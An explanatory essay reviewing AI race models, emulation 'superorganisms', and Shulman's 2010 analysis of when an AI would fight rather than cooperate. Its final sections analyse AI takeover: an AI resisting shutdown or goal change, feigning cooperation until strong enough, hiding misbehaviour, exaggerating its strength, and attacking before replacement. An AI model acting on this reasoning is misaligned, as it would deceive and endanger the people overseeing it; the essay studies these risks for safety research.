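Both models so far award a single prize at the finish. Real companies sell weaker systems in the meantime, and one commenter on the forum post objected that a developer wants to have the best AI for most of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, with earnings in each. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move faster, for example at speed 1.5, but each runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its own gains. Developers copy whichever strategy is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium.

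When the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends on p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its gains. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as fast and each developer keeps its gains with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better if everyone is safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) is below 1, which requires p to be above about 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. As a result, safe behaviour spreads only when 3 × 1.5 × (1 − p) is below 1, which requires p to be above about 78 per cent. When p is between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but competition makes them unsafe. The central result of 2013 therefore also holds in a very different kind of model.

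It no longer holds when the final prize is far off and the earnings in each round matter more. Safe developers can then take over the population, and so can those who start safely and then copy their rival's last move. A long race with profitable products along the way may therefore be less dangerous than a short one.

Han and colleagues also conclude that society gains from unsafe development where p is below 33 per cent, and they call this region the innovation zone. They measure social welfare as the average benefit to the racers. They report that the results still hold if the racers share the setback, but they do not count effects on people outside the race. The name "innovation zone" is reasonable if the setback is a bankruptcy, but not if it is the kind of disaster in the 2013 paper.

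Two later papers from this line of work are about how to deal with unsafe developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models two developers who can promise each other to be safe and are punished if they break the promise. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), sanctions on all unsafe behaviour also suppress useful innovation in some races. Sanctions that apply only after a voluntary commitment avoid suppressing innovation and still reduce unsafe behaviour significantly.

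### Rivals who can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, and they can't strike a bargain or become more careful as the danger gets closer. The second limitation led a commenter on the forum post to doubt that a team's knowledge of its own progress is harmful, since a lab's leaders might invest much more in safety once they believed that their work posed an existential risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had listed a dynamic version of the model among possible refinements. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), made the practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

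*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents one such model. Two firms advance until they decide to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. When firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic that never stops.

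*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal systems for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

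More information makes races safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model and more dangerous in the 2013 model, but the two models deal with different kinds of information. Teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are and then make one irrevocable choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that teams might keep their private knowledge secret when capability or enmity is high, but acknowledged in a footnote that this secrecy could get in the way of agreements. If agreements are possible at all, the footnote probably matters more than the suggestion, because a lab that can't see its rival's progress can't check whether the rival is showing restraint.

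Bargains may also be possible without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two is moderate.

### Numbers for a race between labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race between three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, slower progress gives safety research more time. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule binds all three labs, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about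 4 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs Gan took from another group's scenario. He also set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that labs are racing this hard. It is more useful for comparing policies. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Each lab races harder when there are more labs, as in most cases of the 2013 model. Gan also considers the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. He concludes that it would not slow the race, because a lab would gain as much from speed as before.

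The two models differ on the effects of sharing research. If every lab in Gan's model publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and the race slows to the pace of the common rule. In the 2013 model, a team can still get ahead of an equally capable rival by cutting precautions, so safety would fall to zero if the two teams became equal. Sharing past discoveries while competing on the next one would be closer to this dangerous case, unless it also reduced enmity. Under the d/e rule, sharing that halves the lead must also halve enmity to keep safety the same.

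### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

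The researchers' two preregistered predictions both failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in the other.

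This result fits the idea that rivals lead each other to cut safety, though the researchers had not predicted it. The game does not test the shared disaster central to the 2013 model, because a setback hurt only the player who had it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as the players and finds their policies more extreme than people's.

### Who devised the model

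The plan for a model goes back at least to the 2011 abstract, in which Shulman and Armstrong promised "a simple game-theoretic model of an AI arms race" in the full paper. They said the risk would depend on the number of competitors, random noise in development times, the exchange rate between risk and speed, and how strongly each competitor wanted to develop safe AI first. The 2013 version keeps the first factor unchanged. The last is close to enmity, and µ roughly covers the other two. The abstract does not mention what the teams know about each other, so the result on information, which attracted most of the later argument, may have been added afterwards.

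Shulman's name comes first on the 2011 abstract, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that he led that project. Bostrom's name is not on it. The 2013 report lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did the most work. In its notice of the report, MIRI says only that Shulman "contributed to" it, and a reader of the forum post asked Armstrong about possible variants. The report acknowledges discussions with Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh but does not specify what each author contributed. Shulman therefore has a good claim to a share in the original idea, but any of the three authors could have done the derivations.

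## The 2010 paper on brain emulations that sacrifice themselves for a group

Laboratories and governments consist of people who leak secrets, quarrel and look after themselves, which limits how much the leading team in an AI race can do with its advantage. Models of such a race leave out these problems by treating each team as a single agent with clear goals. In 2010 Shulman described a kind of group, which he called a superorganism, in which these problems would be much smaller. Its members would all be emulations of the same person, and they would accept deletion whenever the group's aims required it.

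The argument starts from economics that Robin Hanson worked out in the 1990s. Shulman had tried out parts of the argument online in 2008.

### What copying does to wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is offered a loan for the computer needed to run a copy of her. The copy would repay the loan from its fees. She accepts if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. More copies follow on the same terms, each lowering fees a little, until fees reach the lowest income at which she thinks life is worth living. Even if most emulated lawyers refused such offers, a few who accepted would be enough to produce this result, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman.

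Hanson later described the resulting wage to Gizmodo as the sum of the cost of the hardware that runs the emulation, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get a second productive emulation to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $100 a year, training costs $1 million, and each copy works for a year. Leaving aside the extra, each copy has to earn $1,100 if there are 1,000 copies, but only $101 if there are a million. Ordinary people could not live on $101 a year, so they would need investments or support.

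Total output would meanwhile grow very fast. Today extra machines bring diminishing returns because the supply of workers grows slowly. Hanson explained in Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that the population of an emulation economy can grow as fast as factories make computers. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that in Hanson's baseline the economy doubles at least every month, compared with about every 15 years now.

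### Two blog posts from November 2008

Hanson expected the move to this economy to be fairly orderly, with no firm far enough ahead to take over the world. Shulman disagreed in two guest posts.

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, started from the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. The project that gets there first no longer needs to hire anyone, and its progress depends on how many computers it has. He called its stock of knowledge s (measured in researcher-years), its hardware h, and the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run e. Knowledge then grows at the rate

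ds/dt = h × e,

where e itself rises with s, because a better design needs less computing power. Knowledge doubles at a steady pace only if e is proportional to s. If it doubles once a year in that case, ten times the hardware makes it double about every five weeks. Shulman thought that a government could supply the extra hardware at once by handing over much of the country's server capacity, and that the result would be an intelligence explosion.

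Whether it would be depends on e. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling of knowledge takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before. Ten times the hardware makes every doubling ten times as fast, but each still takes longer than the last, so the leader gets a burst of progress that gradually fades. Shulman gave no estimate of e, so he had a good argument for a large jump in the speed of research but not for growth that keeps accelerating.

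Hanson objected that if a project could run an emulated engineer for $50 a day and rent the same engineer out for $500, keeping the engineer for its own work would cost it $500 a day in lost revenue. A rival with money could hire equally good help at that price. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that a project with sole knowledge of the design would be foolish to sell it early, since nobody could protect the secret afterwards. He also found it absurd to expect governments to leave such a firm in private hands. Hanson seems right about a firm that rents out its emulations, and Shulman about one that hides them. A state project could keep its emulations secret more easily than a firm that needs revenue.

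The other post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", appears in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Shulman asked what happens when an emulation can no longer pay its rent. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, living in one of Google's server farms. When a new programming language comes into use, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and the Alices know that Google will soon delete them all. They are numerous, skilled and close to one another, and most other emulations expect the same fate before long. Shulman doubted that they would accept this peacefully, and concluded that the owners of capital would probably lose it unless they could reliably make emulations obey even when that meant sacrificing themselves. But anyone who could do that could also take over the world, so Hanson's peaceful competitive economy seemed to require the same control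 over emulations that would make a singleton possible.

Hanson doubted that such obedience would exist early on, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Shulman replied in the comments that a government could scan people it trusted, test their copies exhaustively, and regularly replace the copies with fresh ones from the original file. That reply already contained most of the ideas in the 2010 paper.

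### How deletion makes a group productive and loyal

People work much better at some times than at others, so Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the state in which it worked best. For each short task, the group would start a rested, focused copy from that state, let it do the task, and delete it to free the computer for the next one. For a longer job, a copy would first study the problem, and the group would then save its state and start new copies from it to do the parts. Shulman guessed that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

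Shulman thought experiments would matter more in the long run, because their benefits accumulate. An emulation group could, for example, teach mathematics in different ways to thousands or millions of copies of the same person, delete all but the most successful, and start the next round from those. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so this research would depend on deleting the failures. Some improvements might work only on the person the group had experimented on, and the group would keep that advantage to itself.

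The same methods could produce loyal workers. Copies of a saved emulation start with exactly its motives. The group could put copies through staged temptations, watch what happened in their software, and choose a saved state whose copies passed every test. Experience might still change a copy's values, but if every copy consented to deletion after a limited time, none would live long enough for its values to drift.

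Some people might agree to all this without any special training. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity with some later person. Someone who agrees might see being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He pointed out that this question concerns a person's successor and not a "sibling" copy alive at the same time, and the sibling is the harder case. But a soldier who would die for her country doesn't need a theory of identity, and she might be willing to die a hundred million times so long as other copies carried on with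 her life and commitments.

Even a selfish founder has a reason to make her copies care about each other. If A expects to become both B and C, and cares equally about both, she does best when B and C care about each other as much as they care about themselves.

Hanson had already written in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly, and that some might put one authority in charge of how many copies to make. Shulman mainly added the idea that deletion could increase both productivity and loyalty, and a discussion of the political consequences.

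### How markets and states would select for such groups

Superorganisms could spread without most people's approval. Suppose that a day's hardware costs $100 and that competition has pushed the daily wage down to the same amount. If a new lineage's copies do 10 per cent more work, each earns $110 a day and can bid the price of hardware up to $105. The older emulations, which still earn $100, can no longer pay for their hardware. Shulman argued that in such a market even a modest advantage would let superorganisms displace emulations that act in their own interest.

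Shulman also saw a way for superorganisms to profit from their experiments. An improved worker earns little for its inventors if it copies itself freely, because the copies push wages back down. Members of a superorganism would avoid excess copying because they shared the group's aims, so the group wouldn't need courts to stop them. But this wouldn't deter thieves, who would gain more by stealing a member if the group kept wages high. In Hanson's *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, an emulation (or "em") costs $10 a year to create but wages are $100, and many people are tempted to keep hidden copies as slaves.

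Shulman expected that any country that banned these practices would fall behind its international competitors. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while a less regulated one doubles every three, the second will be about 20 times as large as the first after a year. The stricter country would have to drop its rules or accept that its rival could soon dominate it. At today's growth rates, a similar gap would take generations to open, so this part of the argument depends heavily on Hanson's growth estimates.

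### A war that costs the attacker 90 per cent of its people

Shulman gives the example of two rival powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

Attackers who care about their own survival must each weigh a 10 per cent chance of living through the war. If death is worth 0 and life in peace is worth 1, the attack is worthwhile only if life after victory is worth more than 10, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. It is hard to think of any conquest that would make a survivor's life ten times as good, so retaliation deters them.

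A superorganism deletes and replaces members every day, so in Shulman's terms, these losses would be no worse than ordinary turnover. The group loses only the time it needs to regrow. If 10 per cent of its members survive, the population has to double about 3.3 times to return to full strength, which takes ten weeks if it doubles every three weeks. After that, the group has its rival's territory and resources as well as its own.

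This also changes the argument about nuclear weapons and a lead in AI. A state that cares about its citizens needs an almost perfect disarming strike before it will attack, but a superorganism might attack even if many of the enemy's weapons would survive. If both powers are superorganisms, each has a reason to strike first.

The two populations are probably less different than this, though. Self-concerned emulations could keep backups, and anyone who counted a restored backup as survival would lose only some recent memories. But each would need a surviving backup and someone to pay for a new computer, while a superorganism would need only a few good saved states. Retaliation that wiped out 90 per cent of the population would also damage power stations and chip factories, so recovery might take much longer than ten weeks. An opponent could still deter a superorganism by threatening something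 it cares about, such as its hardware or its chance of achieving its aims.

### An easier singleton, for better or worse

Shulman connected superorganisms to two dangers that Bostrom had described. The first was that emulations with objectionable values might take over and impose those values permanently. The second was that competition among emulations with no authority above them might gradually remove happiness, humour or even conscious experience from the world. Superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which increases the first danger but reduces the second, because a singleton can stop the competition.

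A government could copy a brain emulation of one trusted official billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, and replace each copy before its views changed. It could also assign a copy to watch each resident. Such a government would not depend, as dictators always have, on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Shulman noted that it could use the same staff to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

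Shulman also thought unrestrained competition would be very bad. If a change to the emulation software raises productivity but carries some risk of insanity or altered values, every group has to adopt it or be outcompeted. After many such changes, the population might contain nothing that earlier humans or emulations would have valued. If the competition spread into space, the winners might be the groups that used almost all the resources they found to colonise faster.

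Groups that distrusted each other might still be able to form a singleton by treaty, using emulations as inspectors. Each inspection team would contain copies of emulations from every party to the treaty. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. All its members would check the same incoming data, and any one could raise the alarm independently. Its messages would be public, and short to leave no room for codes. The team would regularly return to a saved state and forget whatever it had seen.

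Each country would have inspectors it had tested itself, which solves much of the problem of trusting a neutral machine. However, a host that built the computers and sensors might be able to feed the whole team false information, even if the software were open source. The treaty also couldn't start until both sides had reliable superorganisms, although it is supposed to make the race to create them safer. Shulman acknowledged that competition might already have produced inhuman values by then. He therefore recommended choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations with great care, so that any later singleton would have values closer to human ones.

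### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011) responded to the paper that October in *Shulman On Superorgs*, after a forum post complained that he had never mentioned it. He agreed that working together can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values are an easy way to get them.

Hanson's general argument came from biology and history. Values are closely matched within one animal's brain and less so within a family or a species. Members of a team or a firm share more values than members of a nation. If sharing values on a large scale were easy, more of the winners in past competition should have done it. Hanson suggested two reasons why it might be hard. A mind's values may not be stored in a small separate file that one can copy to other minds. And when parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, which makes the differences hard to find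 and correct. Even a group with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. He thought Shulman had shown at most that groups with shared values would be somewhat larger than today's.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because no family or nation could restore its members from a file. Hanson's objection to relying on such a file is better. If only one central emulation persists and all the others are brief copies, the group forgets most of what its members learn. Copies that specialise in different jobs can't easily merge back into one mind. The group can keep the version that does best on average, but that version may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

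Shulman partly allowed for this, since his groups save new states after a copy has studied a problem. But a copy that keeps its new skills also keeps any change in its loyalties, and a reset removes both. The group could test its specialists again before saving them, but it would need more testing the more specialists it had and the longer they trained. I think this problem is the most important gap in the paper. It suggests that superorganisms would do well at routine work and badly at work that takes years of varied experience.

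Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, all without superorganisms. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. Selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, which requires much less of them than devotion to a group. The emulation economy would need property rights anyway to prevent theft and enslavement by outsiders, and could extend them to copies of the same person with little extra effort.

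This reasonably answers the point about productivity, but only partly answers the story of the Alices. Unlike bankrupt farmers, who lived far apart, failed in different years and had different interests, the Alices live in the same building, face deletion on the same day and think alike. Contracts would help even less in the war example, because no court has authority over either side.

In an addition to his post, Hanson accepted that copies of one intensely trained emulation might do all the work in some range of tasks, and that these copies would agree more easily with one another. He saw no reason to expect this at much larger scales, and concluded that there is "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". He also suggested that the Singularity Institute's interest in building a benevolent ruler had distracted Shulman from how emulations would really live.

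Some readers thought that last remark unfair, and Hanson defended it in the online discussion as a comment on social context. One reader argued that the parts of a future civilisation would not evolve separately, since information travels fast and cheaply. Hanson replied that separate evolution only requires the parts to be less than completely interdependent. The same reader argued that a large union can survive a few rebels if they are weak enough. This seems correct, and it means that a superorganism could tolerate some drift. The reader also expected a monopolies commission to break up any group that grew too large. Shulman answered that a commission with that much power would itself be a singleton.

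He added that he did not expect brain emulation to come first, and that some of the paper's points also applied to other kinds of software. He had already made the same argument about intelligent programs in general in the abstract for *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar he gave in Oxford in January 2010. The steps about copying and deletion work without a human original, but the reasons a soldier or a follower of Parfit might have for accepting deletion depend on the software being an emulation of that person.

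### Short-lived copies and clans in The Age of Em

Hanson's book on brain emulations, *The Age of Em* (2016), has much in common with the 2010 paper. According to its chapter summaries, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Many of their tasks take about an hour of the copy's own time. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, a little below Shulman's "severalfold", but give up the chance to learn from the task, an objection Hanson had raised in 2011. Emulations see a spur's end as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

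All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Members trust their clan more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans act as units when they borrow money, accept legal liability, bargain over pay and take part in politics, and they try to keep members from quarreling or competing with each other. Police spurs can study private information and report only the crimes they find, much like Shulman's treaty inspectors.

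But clans in Hanson's book work alongside other clans inside firms and cities rather than merging into a world government. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics. His emulations need strong policies against clan nepotism, which suggests that he took loyalty between copies more seriously than in 2008, when he had asked about twins. He writes that emulations need not fear death in war but would still fear the destruction it causes. This is close to the point about backups, and leaves more room for deterrence than Shulman did.

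Hanson and Shulman therefore agree on much about an emulation's working day but disagree about how far its loyalty extends. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation and applies standard social science to them. Shulman asked what a government or an ambitious group might do to end the competition, a question that Hanson's main scenario mostly leaves out. Bostrom also discussed superorganisms in *Superintelligence*.

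### Emulation as a route to safe AI

In their 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Shulman and Salamon considered whether emulations should come before AI despite these dangers. Salamon, who delivered the talk, said that emulated researchers could build AI faster than human ones, a single clan might take over, and competition could destroy values, so emulation would not be a safe place to stop. But she thought it probably improved the odds compared with people building AI without emulations.

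One reason was that emulations would start with human values and fairly familiar behaviour, so people could prepare rules and safeguards in advance. Another was that fast emulations would have more time to design safety measures. If a project had a four-year lead, as the United States had with the atomic bomb, and its emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have four thousand subjective years for this work.

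Computers would also seem slower to such fast minds. Salamon mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so their experimental AIs would not keep getting faster relative to them. This would make it easier for the emulations to follow what those AIs were doing.

The slower computers have a drawback that isn't mentioned in the talk. The researchers would have four thousand years to think but only four years of computing. Theoretical work on safety would go a thousand times faster, but any test that had to run a large AI system would take as long as before. The researchers would also have to remain trustworthy for four thousand years. Regular resets could keep their values stable, but each new copy would have to learn its predecessors' results from notes, so Hanson's objection about lost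 learning would apply again. Salamon suggested testing people repeatedly and placing them in tightly controlled roles. She compared this to a prison under constant surveillance, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Hardware is hard to influence, but she thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so more money for neuroscience research might help. But progress in all three would also speed up AI modelled on the brain. Funding emulation research might therefore bring forward the kind of AI that the plan was supposed to delay, and she did not know whether it would speed up emulation or that kind of AI more.

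## The 2010 paper on when an AI would fight rather than cooperate

Unlike a brain emulation, which would start out with human motives, an AI built from scratch might want nothing that people want. Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Self-Aware Systems, had argued in 2008 that almost any such AI would have reasons to grab resources and protect itself. Shulman, who had already sent Omohundro comments on his work, considered a case that this argument leaves open, in which an AI might be able to defeat humanity but can't be sure of it.

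### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. For example, an AI whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to get more computers, because they would help it win more games.

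The first drives on Omohundro's list are for an AI to improve itself and to behave more like the rational agent of economics, which has a utility function (a numerical score for every possible outcome) and chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Such an AI will also protect its utility function from change. The chess program would resist being given a new goal because it judges the change by its current goal, and it would win fewer games with a new one. It will also protect its measure of success, because a program that tampers with its own win counter stops winning real games. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. An AI's last drives are to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

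All this is about what an AI has some reason to do. Nearly everyone has some reason to want more money, but few people rob banks, partly because most robberies fail and most people have something to lose.

### An AI that might lose

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI has a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating humanity. Whether it attacks depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, from a successful attack and from a failed one. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the AI does better by attacking when

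p × W + (1 − p) × F > C,

where W is the value it places on winning, F the value of failing and C the value of cooperating. Setting W at 1 and F at 0 reduces this to p > C.

If an AI wants as many resources as possible, and people will let it have a thousandth of what it could seize, then C is 0.001 and the AI attacks once its chance of winning passes 0.1 per cent. Another AI, whose wants take few resources to satisfy, already has a C of 0.95 and attacks only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure them for a real system. Shulman reasoned the same way about war in his paper on superorganisms.

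Shulman argued that a weak AI is less likely to attack, as well as less likely to win if it does. Suppose the values of C among many possible AIs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Only the 30 per cent with C below 0.3 will attack, and 30 per cent of those will succeed, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 9 per cent. If nearly all of them are like the first AI, with C at 0.001, nearly all will attack and the chance rises to about 30 per cent. The argument is therefore reassuring only if cooperation is worth something to many of the AIs, and Omohundro's drive to acquire resources is a reason to doubt that.

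The AI's decision also depends on how it values failure. It attacks when its chance of winning, p, is above (C − F)/(W − F), where C, F and W are the values it places on cooperating, failing and winning. Suppose W is 1 and C is 0.6. If failure means deletion, valued at 0, the AI needs a chance of more than 60 per cent. If people would only confiscate some of its computers and leave it with 0.5, it needs more than 20 per cent. Lenient treatment of failed rebels therefore makes rebellion more attractive, unless people treat loyal AIs better still.

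### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

Shulman offered two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can build robustly safe AIs. One is to build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might get close to its maximum reward just by continuing to receive a signal that people can cut off if they suspect misbehaviour. It would then have very little to gain from a takeover and much to lose.

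The wants don't have to be completely satiable for this to help. Compare an AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount with one that values them by the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before:

| Share of all resources promised to the AI | Chance of winning needed if value is proportional | Chance of winning needed if value is a square root |
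|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |

The second AI is risk-averse. It would rather have a guaranteed quarter of the resources than a 49 per cent chance of all of them. Proposals to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources depend on the same utility curve.

Designers who can't reliably give an AI human values may not be able to give it modest goals either. Modest goals are probably easier to instill, because far more possible goals are modest than match human values. But a small error could matter a lot. An AI with a modest main goal and a slight remaining desire for resources will behave well until it is nearly certain of winning, and will then attack to get more resources.

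Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, raised a subtler problem, though he was not writing about Shulman's proposal. Even an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them to recheck its count, because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he made the same point in the book with ten paperclips. He added the condition that no other action has a higher expected value, which could easily be false if acquiring the resources required an attack that might fail.

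Whether an AI with easily satisfied wants cooperates depends on what it would lose by fighting and failing. If it only cares whether it once made 32 paperclips, nobody can take that away from it. Failing is then worth as much to it as cooperating (F equals C), so any chance of winning justifies an attack. If it wants the paperclips to go on existing, people can threaten to melt them down. An AI that is 99.9 per cent satisfied would then need a chance of winning above 99.9 per cent to justify an attack. The wants therefore have to be ongoing as well as easy to satisfy, which is an advantage of the reward signal.

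People might also cut off the signal by mistake, or because a newer model has come out. If the AI thinks there is an even chance of that however well it behaves, a reward worth 0.95 has an expected value of only about 0.48, and the AI needs only half the chance of winning to prefer fighting. It also has a reason to hide anything that people might take for misbehaviour.

Developers in a race might not want modest AIs anyway, because an AI that already has nearly everything it wants has little reason to work hard unless its reward depends on the work.

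### Promises to share the gains

Shulman's other remedy was for people to make credible commitments to potentially threatening AI systems, to narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning. They would have to offer the AI enough of whatever it wants, but they wouldn't need any control over its goals.

An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount might need a very large offer before it would cooperate. Bostrom pointed out that a civilisation able to build self-copying space probes could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with little more than the resources needed to build the first probe. The whole Earth would be worth almost nothing to an AI with ambitions on that scale, so people would have to promise it a share of space. That might still be a good bargain for them, since half of the reachable universe would satisfy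 most human purposes about as well as all of it.

The offer's value to the AI depends on how likely it thinks people are to keep their word. If they promise a share worth 0.5 and the AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they will deliver it, C is 0.1. The AI has good reason to doubt them, because it would have to give up its chance to attack years before most of its share was due. Governments change, courts don't generally recognise software as a party to a contract, and a deleted AI can't sue. A record of keeping smaller promises to earlier systems would help, but it would be weak evidence that people would keep a promise of half the universe.

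People would have just as much reason to distrust the AI. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom suggested that an AI could make itself trustworthy by adopting a final goal of keeping its commitments and letting others verify that it had done so, citing Shulman's 2010 paper in a footnote. But people who could read an AI's goals reliably enough to confirm such a change would already have solved much of the problem that the deal was meant to work around.

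If the size of the offer to a potentially threatening AI depends on p, the AI also gains by exaggerating its strength, and a developer could gain by building a more dangerous system than necessary. Offering all AIs the same amount would avoid this, but the amount would have to be large enough for the most dangerous one.

### Why a weak AI might behave well

The calculation so far compares attacking now with cooperating permanently. An AI that is getting stronger can also cooperate now and attack later. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of winning today and a 90 per cent chance in two years, and that permanent cooperation is worth 0.5. Attacking today is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the AI will cooperate fully for two years and then attack.

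Its good behaviour is then poor evidence about its goals. If people think a new AI is equally likely to be benevolent or pretending, and both kinds pass every test, they learn nothing from the results. If a pretender instead has a one-in-ten chance of failing each test, passing ten tests raises the probability of benevolence from 50 per cent to only about 74 per cent.

Shulman co-wrote at least two documents that describe this danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warns that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful, and the 2011 abstract by Shulman and Armstrong repeats the warning. Shulman had co-authors on both, so neither shows that the idea was his.

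In their 2010 conference paper *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*, Joshua Fox and Shulman argue against the hope that an AI would become kinder as it became more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Helm later cited it among works arguing that a very powerful AI with goals unlike ours could be disastrous. One reason to doubt that intelligence would bring kindness comes from comparing what an AI would gain by fighting and by cooperating. People do well by cooperating mainly because they need one another and can punish one another. As an AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, so it may gain less by cooperating, and its chance of winning a fight rises. If it were kind only because cooperating was the better option, greater intelligence would remove its reason to be kind.

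The argument that an AI would pretend to cooperate, perfectly and for a long time, has weak points. The AI would have to understand its situation and hide its aims well from the moment it had any worth hiding, and early systems might be bad at this. Waiting is also risky if developers often retrain or replace their models. In the example above, a 60 per cent chance of replacement within two years cuts the value of waiting from 0.9 to 0.36. Permanent cooperation, at 0.5, would then be the better choice, provided that people keep their promises even to AIs they have replaced. If there is no such promise and replacement is almost certain, the AI's best option may be to attack at once, with a 20 per cent chance of success. Such attacks would be dangerous, but four in five would fail, and those failures would warn people while the systems were still weak enough to stop.

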